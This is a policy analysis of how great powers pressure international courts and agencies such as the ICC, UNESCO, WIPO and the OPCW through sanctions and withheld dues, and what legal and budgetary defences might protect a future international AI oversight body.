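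Votes and budget amendments are also lawful, which makes them harder to recognise as punishment. Governments announce sanctions on a judge publicly, and the judge can describe their effects, but when the Fifth Committee declines to create an investigator's post, the decision is recorded in the minutes as a saving.

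## Does punishment change what international bodies decide?

Punishment can affect a body's decisions in four ways. The first is reversal, where the body withdraws or overturns a decision it has already made. The second is quiet restraint, where it treats the powerful state more gently in later cases, for instance by opening fewer investigations. The third is delay, as with the UN's late Xinjiang assessment. The fourth is disablement, where the body can no longer do the work, even if its officials are as willing as before.

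International bodies rarely reverse a decision openly under pressure, but the UN did so in June 2016. It had published a list of forces that had killed and maimed children, which included the Saudi-led coalition fighting in Yemen. Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, took the coalition off the list within days. He said publicly that countries might otherwise have withdrawn money from UN programmes, which would have hurt millions of other children. Saudi Arabia denied making threats. Ban could reverse the decision so quickly because the list was his own and he needed no vote or hearing to change it.

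### The Afghanistan investigation

Judges at the International Criminal Court can't change their position so easily, and the Court's Afghanistan case is the longest test of whether American pressure affects their decisions. In November 2017 Fatou Bensouda, then the prosecutor, asked the judges for permission to investigate the Taliban, Afghan government forces, and American soldiers and CIA officers.

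| Date | American pressure | Decision at the Court |
|---|---|---|
| March–April 2019 | Threatened visa bans, then revoked Bensouda's visa | Judges refused to allow the investigation |
| March 2020 | Visa restrictions still in force | Appeals judges allowed it |
| June–September 2020 | Sanctions order, then sanctions on two officials | No change |
| September 2021 | None; Biden had lifted the sanctions in April | The new prosecutor, Karim Khan, gave allegations against Americans low priority |
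| October 2022 | None | Judges let the investigation resume, with a narrower scope |
| April 2023 | None | Appeals judges restored the full scope |
| July 2026 | Sanctions on officials, and a new campaign to "dismantle" the Court | Judges ordered a separate investigation of the Taliban |
| October–November 2026 | Sanctions on the Court itself | Judges closed the original investigation; prosecutors appealed |

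The ICC judges' 2019 refusal to authorize an Afghanistan investigation looked suspicious at the time. They ruled a week after Washington revoked Bensouda's visa, according to *ICC judges turn down request for Afghanistan war crimes probe*. Courthouse News quoted their view that the request met every legal requirement but that the prospects of success were "extremely limited". FIDH, a federation of human rights groups, accused them of "bowing to the pressure campaign of the Trump administration". If they did bow, the United States gained less than a year, because the appeals judges overruled them the following March.

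Khan's decision in 2021 mattered more in practice, because it stopped most work on the allegations against Americans. He said he would concentrate on the Taliban and the local branch of Islamic State and "deprioritise other aspects of this investigation", as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Splitting the ICC's Afghanistan Investigation* (2026). No American sanctions were in force by then. Khan may have feared their return, but he also had limited staff, and the Taliban had just taken over Afghanistan. The decision did not prevent the United States from sanctioning him in February 2025.

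### How the judges closed the case

On 15 July 2026 the three judges of Pre-Trial Chamber II, who supervise the case before any trial, told the prosecutors to open a second investigation if they still thought the legal conditions were met. It would cover Taliban crimes against women and girls since 2021, which six member states had asked the Court to examine. Nobody had asked the judges to separate these crimes from the rest. The judges reportedly found these crimes "materially different" from the conduct in the original investigation (Brezar 2026, *ICC separates Taliban probe from US case*).

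The prosecutors asked the judges to reconsider. The judges refused on 3 September and gave the prosecutors until 15 September to comply. The Court opened the second case in October. On 5 November the judges moved the existing warrants against four Taliban leaders into it, and a week later they closed the first case. The ICC's *Decision closing the situation in the Islamic Republic of Afghanistan* (2026) sets out this history.

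The judges cite two legal grounds for closing the file. The first is their "inherent judicial powers", which no rule spells out but which a court needs to keep its proceedings fair and lawful. The second is regulation 66ter, which the Court's judges had adopted less than a month before the July order. It lets a chamber close a file after the prosecutor has reported in writing that no further work is likely.

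The prosecutors had made no such report. In August they told the judges that one would not be appropriate until the dispute over the split ended. They later said that their inquiries were continuing, according to Rawadari's *The ICC Must Reverse the Closure of the Original Afghanistan Situation* (2026), a statement by 26 Afghan groups and their allies. The judges treated the condition as satisfied anyway, because the prosecutors had not shown that they could investigate effectively outside the Taliban case, according to Reuters' *Judges close part of ICC Afghanistan investigations* (2026). ABC News' *International Criminal Court limits Afghanistan investigation to Taliban crimes* (2026) reports that the decision mentions "significant limitations" on the prosecutors' ability to investigate and secure evidence but does not elaborate.

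The judges also said they wanted legal certainty, transparency and the proper administration of proceedings. The lawyers Priya Urs and Miles Jackson, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Pre-Trial Chamber II of the ICC Closes (or Attempts to Close?)* (2026), find this "difficult to take at face value". They have the better reading of the regulation, which plainly leaves the prosecutor to decide whether any work remains. The timing was also odd, because two appeals over the split were pending and the Appeals Chamber had, only the day before, given victims' lawyers until 3 December to comment.

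Besides the inquiry into Americans, the closure ends those into Islamic State's Afghan branch, the former government's forces and the Taliban's conduct before August 2021. Human Rights Watch, in *ICC* (2026), warned that the closure could hinder victims' path to justice. The prosecutors have appealed, and the regulation allows them to reopen the file later.

### Did the sanctions cause the closure?

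The case for blaming the sanctions is fairly strong on its face. Brezar cites diplomats who told Middle East Eye, a news site, that in December 2025 Washington had demanded an end to both the Afghanistan and Palestine investigations as a condition for lifting sanctions on officials. Eleven months later, and five weeks after the United States sanctioned the whole Court, the judges closed one of the two. They acted without a request and on a doubtful reading of a new rule. Closing an inactive file is normal at the Court, but prosecutors usually end their own investigations, as they did with Georgia in 2022 and Kenya in 2023.

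But the judges had ordered the split in July, before the October sanctions. The chamber had also refused permission for the investigation in 2019 and narrowed its scope in 2022, when the United States was applying no sanctions. Rosario Aitala, who presided over the closure, was already on the chamber in 2019, according to the Office of Public Counsel for Victims' *Submissions in the general interest of the Victims* (2019). He may simply have thought for seven years that the investigation was hopeless.

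The judges' personal circumstances are mixed evidence on whether the threat of sanctions influenced them. Aitala and Sergio Ugalde Godínez, another of the three, had already shown some courage by issuing the warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023. But none of the three was under American sanctions when they closed the case, so they had more to lose, such as the use of their credit cards, than a judge who had already been sanctioned.

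The sanctions could also have led to the closure without frightening anybody, by making evidence harder to collect. If the judges meant this by "significant limitations", they could have described the prosecutors' difficulties honestly and still have given Washington what it wanted. The Taliban's hold on Afghanistan and the lack of American cooperation would hamper investigators too, and the decision does not separate their effects from those of the sanctions.

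The pressure and the closure coincided, so some influence is plausible, but the timing can't show what the judges would have done without sanctions. Even Rawadari and its co-signatories, who condemned the closure, said they did not claim that sanctions had determined the outcome. At most, American pressure probably hastened the formal end of an inquiry into Americans that prosecutors had largely abandoned in 2021.

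The closure has not brought the Court any relief so far, and the sanctions were still in force when its members met at the end of November. Reuters pointed out that closing a file does not change the Rome Statute, so the Court can still claim jurisdiction over Americans in another case. The United States sanctioned Tomoko Akane in 2026, although she had sat with Aitala on the chamber that ruled in its favour in 2019 by refusing the investigation.

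### The warrant and the vote that stood

The United States has pressed the Court even harder over Israel, with less effect. The Court issued its warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu in November 2024, five months after the US House of Representatives passed a bill to sanction the Court's staff. The warrant was still in force in mid-November 2026, after the United States had sanctioned half the Court's judges and then the Court itself.

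The outcome may have differed from Afghanistan because judges would have to explain in public why the evidence or the law no longer supports the warrant before withdrawing it, in a case that governments and journalists follow closely. The American part of the Afghanistan case had no publicly named suspects and no warrants, so the judges could end it for reasons that sounded administrative.

UNESCO's admission of Palestine also stood. Its members never reversed the vote, and after eleven years it was Congress that gave way.

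But the ban on funding may have worked better on other agencies, where no vote took place. When the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) applied to join the WHO in 1989, a year before Congress passed its first ban, Secretary of State James Baker said he would recommend ending all American contributions to any organisation that raised the PLO's status. The WHO's members postponed the application.

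After the UNESCO vote in 2011, Palestinian officials talked of applying to more than a dozen other UN bodies. Ban Ki-moon warned that this would cost the agencies money and hurt the people they served. Within days the Palestinian foreign minister said his government would concentrate on full UN membership instead. In the decade that followed, no UN specialised agency that depended on American dues admitted Palestine. Palestine joined the UN's industrial development agency in 2018, but the United States had left that agency in 1996, so it had no American dues to lose.

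This pattern suggests that the ban deterred applications, though the Palestinians also had diplomatic reasons to put the UN itself first. The ban was also never entirely automatic. When Palestine joined the UN climate convention in 2016, the Obama administration argued that the convention was a treaty, not an agency, and kept funding it. UNESCO's vote is famous because the threat failed there. The agencies that never had to vote attracted much less attention, and a count of reversed decisions would omit them.

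### Measuring restraint across many rulings

To detect quiet restraint by judges, researchers need hundreds of comparable rulings and some record of what governments wanted. The European Union's Court of Justice provides both. Governments can submit written arguments in cases to which they are not parties, so their wishes are recorded before the judges rule.

In *Judicial Behavior under Political Constraints* (2008), Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla used these filings to study the court's rulings from 1987 to 1997. They weighted each government by its votes in the Council, where ministers pass EU laws, because those votes measure its power to change a law after a ruling it dislikes. They found that the court was more likely to rule for the side with more government support, and concluded that judges fear being overruled or ignored.

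A government with a good legal argument is more likely to file it and also more likely to win, so the court's agreement with governments need not come from fear. Carrubba and colleagues tried to account for this by including the opinion of the court's Advocate General, a legal adviser who recommends an outcome. But Stone Sweet and Brunell (2012), in *The European Court of Justice, State Noncompliance, and the Politics of Override*, reanalysed the same data and argued that the threat of being overruled was rarely credible, because governments seldom agree enough to act together.

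*Judicial Independence and Political Uncertainty* (Larsson and Naurin, 2016) uses a sharper test. A large majority of governments can change some EU laws, while changes to others need unanimity. If judges worry about being overruled, they should follow governments' views more closely where a majority is enough. The court followed that pattern in its rulings from 1997 to 2008 on questions referred by national courts. Differences in legal merit alone would not easily explain the pattern, so it is better evidence of caution than the earlier study.

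Legislatures routinely overrule judges by passing new laws, though, and the judges face no personal penalty such as losing a bank account. The European Court of Human Rights is a closer comparison because it has faced more hostile criticism. British politicians talked for years of leaving its treaty, particularly after it ruled against Britain's blanket ban on voting by convicted prisoners. *Backlash and Judicial Restraint* (Stiansen and Voeten, 2020) compared the court's judgments on established democracies with those on other members as criticism grew, and found that the court became more restrained towards the established democracies that had criticised it.

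Some of that change may be legitimate, because in 2012 the court's member states jointly asked it to leave more decisions to national authorities, as they were entitled to do. The finding is still worrying for an AI body, because these judges became more cautious under criticism and talk of withdrawal, which are mild compared with what the United States has done to judges in The Hague.

### Why restraint is the hardest effect to see

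When an international body reverses a decision, both contradictory decisions are on record, and when it delays one, there is a missed date. When officials hold back from opening a case, there may be no evidence that punishment influenced them, because they can always find a respectable reason not to open it.

Statistics can also fail to show the effect of punishment. Suppose an AI body opens 40 inquiries a year and issues an adverse finding in half of them. After a great power threatens its staff, the body quietly drops the ten inquiries most likely to annoy that power, half of which would have ended in adverse findings. It now opens 30 inquiries and issues 15 adverse findings. The share of inquiries that end in adverse findings is still 50%, and the director can attribute the smaller total to a tight budget.

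Dissenting opinions are one of the few sources of evidence on whether punishment changes what a court decides. *Walking Back Human Rights in Europe?* (Helfer and Voeten, 2020) examines two decades of minority opinions from the Grand Chamber of the European human rights court. A growing number accused the majority of quietly retreating from the court's earlier protection of rights. The dissenters may have exaggerated, as losing judges sometimes do, but they knew the cases and had taken part in the deliberations. Outsiders would have no such evidence from an inspectorate whose staff issue only agreed reports.

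### Which organisations survive

Disablement is easier to count, at least when the whole organisation disappears. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020), in *Death of International Organizations*, traced 561 intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 and found that 39% no longer existed by 2015. Many ended because of wars and other upheavals rather than retaliation by a single member.

Debre and Dijkstra (2021), in *Institutional Design for a Post-liberal Order*, followed 150 organisations founded between 1815 and 2014 and estimated how different features affected their survival. Only the size of the secretariat clearly mattered, with better-staffed organisations lasting longer. Treaty clauses meant to make an organisation more flexible in a crisis had no measurable effect.

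The result makes sense because a large staff can find new donors, reorganise work and lobby governments. But states also give more staff to organisations they value, and that support, rather than the staff, may be why those organisations survive. Either way, a new AI body would be most fragile in its first years, when it had few employees.

Survival is also a low standard for a body whose job is to make findings. These studies count an organisation as surviving if it still exists, even when a member has stopped its most important work. The World Trade Organization meets that standard, although its appeals court can no longer hear cases.

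## What legal protection do a body and its staff have?

An international body's oldest legal defence is immunity from national police and courts. The model is the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which more than 160 states have joined, including the United States, Russia and China. Member states may not search the UN's premises, seize its property or read its files, and nobody can sue the UN unless it agrees. The UN may hold any currency and move it across borders free of "financial controls, regulations or moratoria of any kind". Its officials and the independent experts it sends on missions are immune from legal process for what they say and do in their work. This immunity belongs to the UN rather than to the person, so the Secretary-General can waive it.

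The International Criminal Court has similar protections. Under the Rome Statute, its judges and prosecutors have the status of ambassadors while on Court business. A 2002 agreement sets out the details and extends protection to ordinary staff, defence lawyers and witnesses, but only about 80 of the Court's 125 members have joined it. The Court's headquarters agreement with the Netherlands adds that country's duties as host.

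The United States joined the UN's convention in 1970 but neither of the Court's treaties, so it owes UN experts some immunity and, in its own view, owes the Court's judges none. In December 2025 Anderson suggested that the US refusal to recognise the Court might protect it from being listed, because Washington would first have to acknowledge that the Court legally existed. Anderson expected this protection to be temporary and thought that listing the Court would probably take a new order. Ten months later the State Department listed the Court under the existing order.

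These treaties cover what a state's own authorities will do, not what banks will do. Some host states also promise services. In its 1947 agreement with the UN, the United States agreed to help supply the New York headquarters with services such as electricity, water, refuse collection and snow removal, but not banking. EU consumer law entitles anyone legally resident in the EU to a basic payment account, with narrow exceptions. A judge in The Hague can try to use that right, but the Court can't because it isn't a consumer.

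### What a World Court ruling can add

The International Court of Justice has twice decided how far immunity protects a UN expert from their own government. In 1985 a UN human rights panel asked one of its members, Dumitru Mazilu of Romania, to write a report on human rights and young people. Romania then kept him from travelling to Geneva and told the UN he was too ill to work. It also argued that an expert has no immunity in the country where he lives. The court unanimously rejected that argument in December 1989. Its opinion was only advisory, and the Romanian government fell a week later, so nobody knows whether it would have complied.

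The second case had a clearer result. Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer, was the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges. After he criticised the Malaysian courts in a magazine interview in 1995, several companies sued him for defamation, eventually for more than $100 million in total. Malaysia's courts did not accept the UN's statement that he had spoken in his official role. In 1999 the World Court held by 14 votes to 1 that he was immune. It also held that national courts must accept the Secretary-General's view of whether an expert was acting officially unless there were "the most compelling reasons" not to. A Malaysian court accepted his immunity the following year.

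The 1999 opinion carried more weight because the 1946 convention requires a state in dispute with the UN to accept such an opinion as decisive. China and Russia rejected that clause when they joined, but the United States did not. The General Assembly, where nobody has a veto, could therefore ask for an opinion on Francesca Albanese, the sanctioned UN rapporteur. The United States would probably reply that her immunity covers only "legal process" and that sanctions are neither a lawsuit nor a prosecution. But the convention also promises experts whatever immunities they need to work independently, and losing every bank account obstructs that work more than most lawsuits would. The UN would have the better argument, but enforcing a win would be harder, since the US Supreme Court held in 2008 that World Court judgments don't automatically bind American courts.

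Immunity has also made it harder for Albanese to defend herself. She asked the UN to challenge her designation or let her do so. In January 2026 the UN replied that it was "not in a position to authorize" a lawsuit, according to the court opinion attached to the ACLU's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026). The UN probably feared that a suit would let an American court judge an expert's official work. Her husband and daughter sued instead.

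### Retaliation as a crime

Article 70 of the Rome Statute makes it a crime to intimidate an official of the Court to influence their work, or to retaliate against one for work already done. The maximum prison sentence is five years. The usual limits of territory and nationality don't apply to this offence, so in theory the Court can charge an American for something done in Washington.

The campaign group No Peace Without Justice argues in *US Sanctions Against ICC President Tomoko Akane* (2026) that the sanctions fit both descriptions. It notes that Secretary of State Rubio tied the sanctions on Akane and the trial lawyer Abdoulaye Seye to their part in the Court's investigations. He also promised to dismantle the Court "brick by brick, if necessary". A prosecutor would therefore have little trouble proving the sanctions' purpose. The United States would answer that a government may lawfully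 refuse to do business with anyone, but the wording of Article 70 does not exempt retaliation by lawful means.

The Court would struggle to get hold of the accused, because it has no police, and it can't hold a trial without the defendant. Its members must make these offences crimes under their own law, but only for acts on their territory or by their own citizens. That requirement doesn't cover an American minister who signs an order in Washington. If a member arrested such a minister during a visit, it would have to decide whether he was immune. It would also have to consider a 2002 American law that authorises the president to use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free Americans held by the Court.

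The Court has so far used Article 70 mainly against people accused of tampering with witnesses. In 2016 it convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a former vice-president of Congo, and four associates, but it already had Bemba in custody. A case over sanctions would also look biased, since the judges would be victims of the sanctions or colleagues of the victims.

Experts quoted in Middle East Eye's *The international community can protect the ICC from Trump's sanctions. Here's how* suggested in early 2025 that the Court could charge Trump with obstructing justice. Charging him now would give Washington a real American suspect to complain about while the Court's members are trying to get the sanctions lifted.

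### A law against obeying American sanctions

The EU's blocking statute applies to the private companies that immunity treaties don't reach. The EU adopted it in 1996 in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. Its annex lists foreign laws that people and companies in the EU must not obey. If the European Commission added Executive Order 14203 to the annex, a Dutch bank could not lawfully close the Court's account because of the sanctions, though it could still close it for another reason. European courts would have to ignore American rulings based on the order. An American software firm's Irish subsidiary would be subject to both the order and the statute, and would have to break one of them. Such a company could ask the Commission for permission to obey the sanctions if disobeying them would seriously harm its own interests or the EU's.

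Anyone the statute covers who loses money because of the listed sanctions may also sue whoever caused the loss for compensation, though successful claims are almost unknown. A court may seize and sell the defendant's assets in Europe. The US government could plead state immunity, so the most likely defendant is a company that withdrew its services.

The statute's hardest test came in 2018, when President Trump left the Iran nuclear deal and the Commission added the restored American sanctions to the annex. Total, Maersk and other large European companies pulled out of Iran anyway, and EU exports there fell by more than half between 2017 and 2019. Most of these companies had far more business in the United States than in Iran, and they could say they were leaving for commercial reasons.

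Enforcement was weak too. *Defending Justice* (2025), a brief by the Palestinian group Al-Haq, which Washington sanctioned five months later, describes limited use of the statute and different approaches among EU members. In Germany the maximum fine for breaking it is €500,000, a tiny fraction of what BNP Paribas paid the American authorities.

A 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice gave some protection to customers whom companies drop to obey listed sanctions. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland had cut off the telephone lines of the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank, without giving a reason, and the bank sued. The Court of Justice held that if the evidence suggests a company dropped a customer to obey the sanctions, the company must prove that it had another motive. If it can't, a national court can treat the cancellation as void. But that court must weigh the harm to the company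 from keeping the customer, and Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States.

The statute has worked at least once on a small scale. In 2007 the Austrian bank BAWAG closed the accounts of about 100 Cubans because an American fund was buying it. Austria opened proceedings against the bank, which then got an exemption from Washington and took the customers back.

A bank's incentives suggest why enforcement matters more than the wording of the annex. The made-up bank earns €300 a year from a judge's account and would lose €30 million if it got into trouble with the US Treasury. If the yearly chance of trouble is one in 10,000, keeping the account costs the bank an expected €3,000 a year, or €2,700 after its earnings. A €500,000 fine for closing the account would outweigh that if the chance of having to pay were above about one in 185. If banking for the Court itself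 also earns €300 but carries a one in 100 chance of trouble, the expected loss is €300,000, and the bank would keep the account only if it thought a fine was at least about 60% likely. No European regulator has come close to enforcing the statute that reliably.

Duval (2026) argues in *Europe Already Has a Weapon to Shield the ICC From Trump* that the Court is a better case for the statute than Iran was, because firms that supply it with meals or electricity have far less to lose in the United States than banks that traded with Iran. This is right about caterers, but the Court also needs a bank, and the Atlantic Council notes that ING, Rabobank and ABN AMRO are deeply integrated into the American financial system and would have to obey American law in their operations there. The statute would therefore help least with banking, the hardest service to replace.

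### Why the Commission has waited

The Commission has often been asked to use the statute. In November 2024, before Trump returned to office, Human Rights Watch (2024) asked it to prepare. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, made the same request in May 2026 (Middle East Eye, *Spain's Sanchez asks EU to block US sanctions on ICC*). Coalition for the ICC's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) lists other supporters, including Belgium, France, Slovenia, the European Parliament and more than 200 civil society organisations. The Court's registrar, Osvaldo Zavala Giler, who runs its administration, complained in October that a "lack of clarity" from Brussels was leaving companies uninformed (Faggionato, 2026, *A top ICC official urges the European Commission to act*).

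The Commission can add the order by a delegated act, which needs no vote in favour and takes effect unless the Parliament or the member governments object. It adopted the Iran update on 6 June 2018, and the update took effect on 7 August. At that pace, it would have to act by early February 2027 for the ban to apply on 7 April, when the main American licence for dealing with the Court expires.

The more likely reason is that the EU hopes to negotiate. The Brussels Times' *US sanctions spark new clash with EU over global justice system* (2026) reports that the EU's statement on the October sanctions welcomed Washington's "readiness to discuss its concerns" with the Court's members. In November, the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called the statute a last resort, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026). The Commission may also fear provoking Trump over trade,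 though Duval says its low profile has emboldened him. The statute could also fail again. TRT World Research Centre's *A Shield with Gaps* argues that the EU can't make its companies put European law ahead of access to American markets. If several banks ignored the ban and went unpunished, others would learn that they could do the same.

These reasons for caution don't justify waiting until April. Banks are deciding now whether to keep the Court as a customer, and a law that comes after they have left would have to force them to return.

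As of 4 December 2026, the Commission had neither used the statute nor set a date. That day, Michael McGrath, the EU's justice commissioner, said the Commission was ready to take any measure needed to protect the Court's work, but that there was still room for diplomacy. He pointed to a recent notice on how EU companies could keep serving the Court, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*.

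### The lawsuits in American courts

American courts can suspend the sanctions directly. So far they have done so for Americans who want to help the Court, but only briefly for a foreigner on the sanctions list.

| Plaintiffs | Court | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Open Society Justice Initiative and four law professors | Federal court in Manhattan | Won a temporary order in January 2021; Biden lifted the sanctions that April |
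| Matthew Smith and Akila Radhakrishnan, American human rights advocates | Federal court in Maine | Won a temporary order in July 2025; the suit was still open in May 2026 |
| Albanese's husband and daughter | Federal courts in Washington | Won a temporary order in May 2026; the appeals court suspended most of it in June |
| Judges Prost, Bossa and Alapini-Gansou | Federal court in Manhattan | Sued in June 2026; the case was open on 9 October |
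| Four human rights groups | US federal court | Sued in August 2026 |

The rulings of 2021 and 2025 rest on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. An American who writes a legal brief for a sanctioned prosecutor is speaking, but the orders treat the brief as a forbidden service. The Manhattan judge noted that the 2020 order restricted speech "if, and only if, it has the function or purpose of benefitting" a listed person. She concluded that it restricted speech because of its content, which a government may do only if it has a very strong reason and the rule is narrow. She found the ban far too broad because it also covered advice on cases that had nothing to do with Americans. The Maine judge found the 2025 order too broad for the same reason. Smith had worked on crimes against the Rohingya in Myanmar and Radhakrishnan on the treatment of Afghan women, and the order stopped both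 from helping the prosecutor with that work.

Both orders protect only the people who sued. In June 2025 the Supreme Court restricted federal judges' power to protect people outside a case, so another American lawyer who wants to advise the Court would have to sue too. The reasoning in the two orders covers speech such as advice, evidence and argument, so it would not help an American company that wanted to sell the Court software or insure its building.

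Judge Richard Leon of the US District Court for the District of Columbia went further for Albanese in May 2026, holding that the First Amendment covered her even in Tunisia because she had lived in the United States, owned a home there and had an American daughter. According to notes on a published copy of the opinion, it is apparently the first to block a sanctions listing because the listing itself broke the law. FDD (2026), a Washington research group that favours tough sanctions, objected that some of the world's most corrupt officials also own American property, and that the Russian foreign minister's daughter was born in New York.

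On appeal, Judge Katsas, joined by one of the other two judges, wrote that foreigners have no First Amendment rights when they speak abroad, whatever their ties to the United States. He cited Supreme Court rulings that support him, and it is safer to assume the appeal will follow his reading. But his opinion still allows a foreigner to challenge the government's treatment of property in the United States, so Albanese could perhaps have argued that it had restricted the use of her flat without a fair procedure. This argument would not help a judge who owns nothing there. The D.C. Circuit also ordered that, while the appeal continues, the government must respect the licences it had given her family.

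The three judges of the Criminal Court argue instead that the sanctions exceed the president's powers under the 1977 emergency law and that no real emergency exists, according to Psaledakis (2026), in *World court judges sue Trump administration over sanctions*. They also complain that the sanctions bar people from submitting evidence and argument in cases before them. American courts seldom question a president's judgment that an emergency exists, so the argument that the sanctions exceed the law looks stronger. Congress excluded the exchange of information from that law, and a witness statement is information. The suit also challenges the sanctions order itself, MLex reported, so a win could help every listed official.

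The rights groups argue that the sanctions deny justice to victims of war crimes (Shelton, 2026, *US imposes new sanctions on ICC president, senior lawyer*). Any American groups among them can use the free-speech rulings of 2021 and 2025, but foreign judges and Palestinian groups can't easily do so.

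## How can a budget be protected from its largest payers?

A court can lift a sanction but can't make a great power pay its dues, so an international body that expects to anger a large payer has to limit the damage one refusal can do. Its members can spread the dues more widely, build up savings, or raise money from companies or investments so that the body depends less on governments.

### Changing the rules on dues

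The UN caps any one member's share of its regular budget at 22%. The cap was 25% until 2000, when the General Assembly lowered it under American pressure. The United States wanted to pay less, but a lower cap also makes a body less dependent on its largest payer. In 1985 Sweden's prime minister, Olof Palme, argued for spreading the UN's dues more evenly to reduce this dependence.

If an AI body copied the UN's scale but capped every member at 10%, the United States and China would together pay 20% instead of 42%, and the other members' combined share would rise from 58% to 80%. Each of the others would pay about 38% more, so Japan's share would go from 6.9% to 9.5%. Japan might well object to paying more so that the two leading AI powers can pay less.

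The international funds that compensate victims of oil spills have tried capping contributions. According to IOPC Funds (2025), Japan received 31.64% of the oil on which one fund charged its 2006 levy. The cap held Japanese companies to 20% of the levy, and companies elsewhere paid 17% more per tonne to make up the difference. The cap lapsed in 2010, once the fund's members together received more than a billion tonnes of oil a year.

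Taking away a debtor's vote protects a budget less than a cap does, because the penalty works only on states that value the vote more than the money. The United States lost its vote at UNESCO in 2013 and paid nothing towards its debt for another ten years. The oil-spill funds have harsher penalties under resolutions of 2016, which limit both voting in elections and claims for compensation when a state has missing reports or unpaid dues, according to Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds* (2023). The limits on compensation give a government a financial reason to settle.

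Advance payments protect a budget only if the payers most likely to withhold money also pay early. In December 2025 the UN's controller welcomed a record level of potential advance payments towards the 2026 budget, Global Issues reported. The UN still ran short the following summer because its two largest payers had not paid.

A stricter rule would make each member deposit two years' dues when it joins and top up the deposit every year. If a member responsible for 22% of the budget stopped paying, the body could cover the missing dues from that member's deposit for two years. A state would probably accept this rule only at the start, while it still wanted the agreement.

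### How long a reserve lasts

A body's reserve cover, in months, also depends on how much it can save and how much other members will add:

Reserve cover = 12R / (B × (s − c − t))

Here R is the reserve, B is the annual budget, s is the share of the budget the body loses, c is the share it saves through cuts, and t is the share others make up. If the cuts and extra contributions cover the whole loss, the reserve stays untouched.

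Suppose a body with an annual budget of $100 million and a reserve of $10 million loses 25% of its income. If it cuts spending by 5% and raises another 5% of its budget from other members, it still has a gap of $15 million a year. The reserve would cover that gap for 8 months, and a reserve of $50 million would cover it for 40 months.

These figures are too optimistic if the cuts take time, as they usually do when most of the money goes on salaries. If the savings in this example start only after six months, the gap until then is $20 million a year, and the body will have spent all of its $10 million by the time they begin.

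The formula also gives the reserve needed for a chosen period. With the same 15% gap, the body would need $60 million to last a four-year American presidential term, and about $180 million, almost twice its annual budget, to last the nearly twelve years that UNESCO waited for American money to return. If the United States and China both stopped paying, the body would lose 42% of its income and the $10 million reserve would run out in less than four months.

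Few bodies hold close to that much. The OPCW, the chemical weapons watchdog, aims to hold €8–9 million in working capital, against dues of €80.0 million in 2026, according to OPCW (2025). If a member with a 22% share stopped paying, the OPCW would lose €17.6 million a year. Without spending cuts or help, €8.5 million would cover that loss for just under six months.

Reserves stay small partly because members would rather have the money back. The OPCW had €3.4 million left over from 2023, mostly because some dues had arrived too late to spend. Its members put about half of that into security and set some aside for work in Syria, but they used €1.2 million to help pay for the ordinary budget, which held down their dues. A hostile member can vote on such decisions too, unless it has lost its vote through arrears. A treaty could protect the reserve by setting a minimum that members can't vote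 to return to themselves.

### Fees from inventors

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency in Geneva, hardly needs its members' dues. Its *Program of Work and Budget for 2026/27* forecasts income of 945 million Swiss francs over the two years, with 96% coming from fees and less than 4%, or 35.2 million francs, from dues. Most of the fees come from inventors who use the Patent Cooperation Treaty to seek protection in many countries with a single application. WIPO expects 560,100 of these applications to bring in 717.7 million francs, or roughly 1,280 francs each.

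The United States is in WIPO's highest class of contributors and pays about 1.14 million francs a year (25 units of 45,579 francs each). If it stopped paying, WIPO would lose about a quarter of one per cent of its income.

WIPO depends far more on American inventors, who file about a fifth of the applications, than on the American government's dues. Chinese applicants file about a quarter. Either government could leave the treaty, but its own inventors would then lose the single application. Either could also stay in and hold back the fees, because inventors usually file at their national patent office, which collects WIPO's fee and passes it on.

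Relying on one product also has commercial risks. *WIPO Looks To Diversify Its Revenue Sources From High Dependence On PCT* (New, 2018) described WIPO's concern about relying so heavily on patent fees. For 2026–27, WIPO expects patent fee income to be 3.5% lower than in its previous budget.

Fees also leave the members in charge of spending, so a state that can't cut off WIPO's money can still delay approval to spend it. Managing IP's *WIPO General Assemblies fail to agree budget* reported that the 2013 annual assemblies ended without an agreed budget and delegates had to come back in December. In the latest round, the United States wanted to remove every mention of the UN's development goals, but the other members kept them in, according to Izquierdo.

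An AI body would find it hard to fund itself through fees, as WIPO does by charging inventors who want patents, because few companies want to be inspected. It could instead charge for something companies want, such as a certificate that member states require before a model goes on sale.

### Charging the state under inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state that has chemical weapons to pay the OPCW for inspecting its stockpile and the factories that made it. These charges once added usefully to the OPCW's budget. In its 2018 financial year, the United States paid €3.5 million in inspection charges on top of €14.4 million in dues, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* (2021).

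The United States and Russia, which had the largest stockpiles, both tried to keep the costs they had to repay as small as possible, according to Kelle's *From Paper to Reality* (2007). The members spent much of their first three annual sessions arguing about how to calculate an inspector's daily salary. They settled on dividing the annual salary by 365 rather than by the number of working days. On a salary of €73,000, that gives €200 a day, while dividing by 220 working days would give about €330. Everyone else's dues had to cover the difference. The two great powers fought over these sums even though Kelle considers them almost negligible beside the cost of destroying the weapons.

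The income then nearly disappeared because the inspected states had destroyed their declared chemical weapons, as they had promised. The United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in 2023 (OPCW, 2024). For 2026, the OPCW expects only €247,835 in inspection charges, about 0.3% of its budget. Members' dues will fund the 210 inspections of ordinary chemical plants it plans for that year.

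An AI body's charges would probably last longer, since companies keep training new models. But the inspected state could refuse to pay. *Financial Statements of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025) names unpaid dues as a "significant risk" and says unpaid inspection bills have added to the organisation's money troubles. Charging per inspection would also let a government claim that the inspectors came for the money.

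### A levy on oil importers

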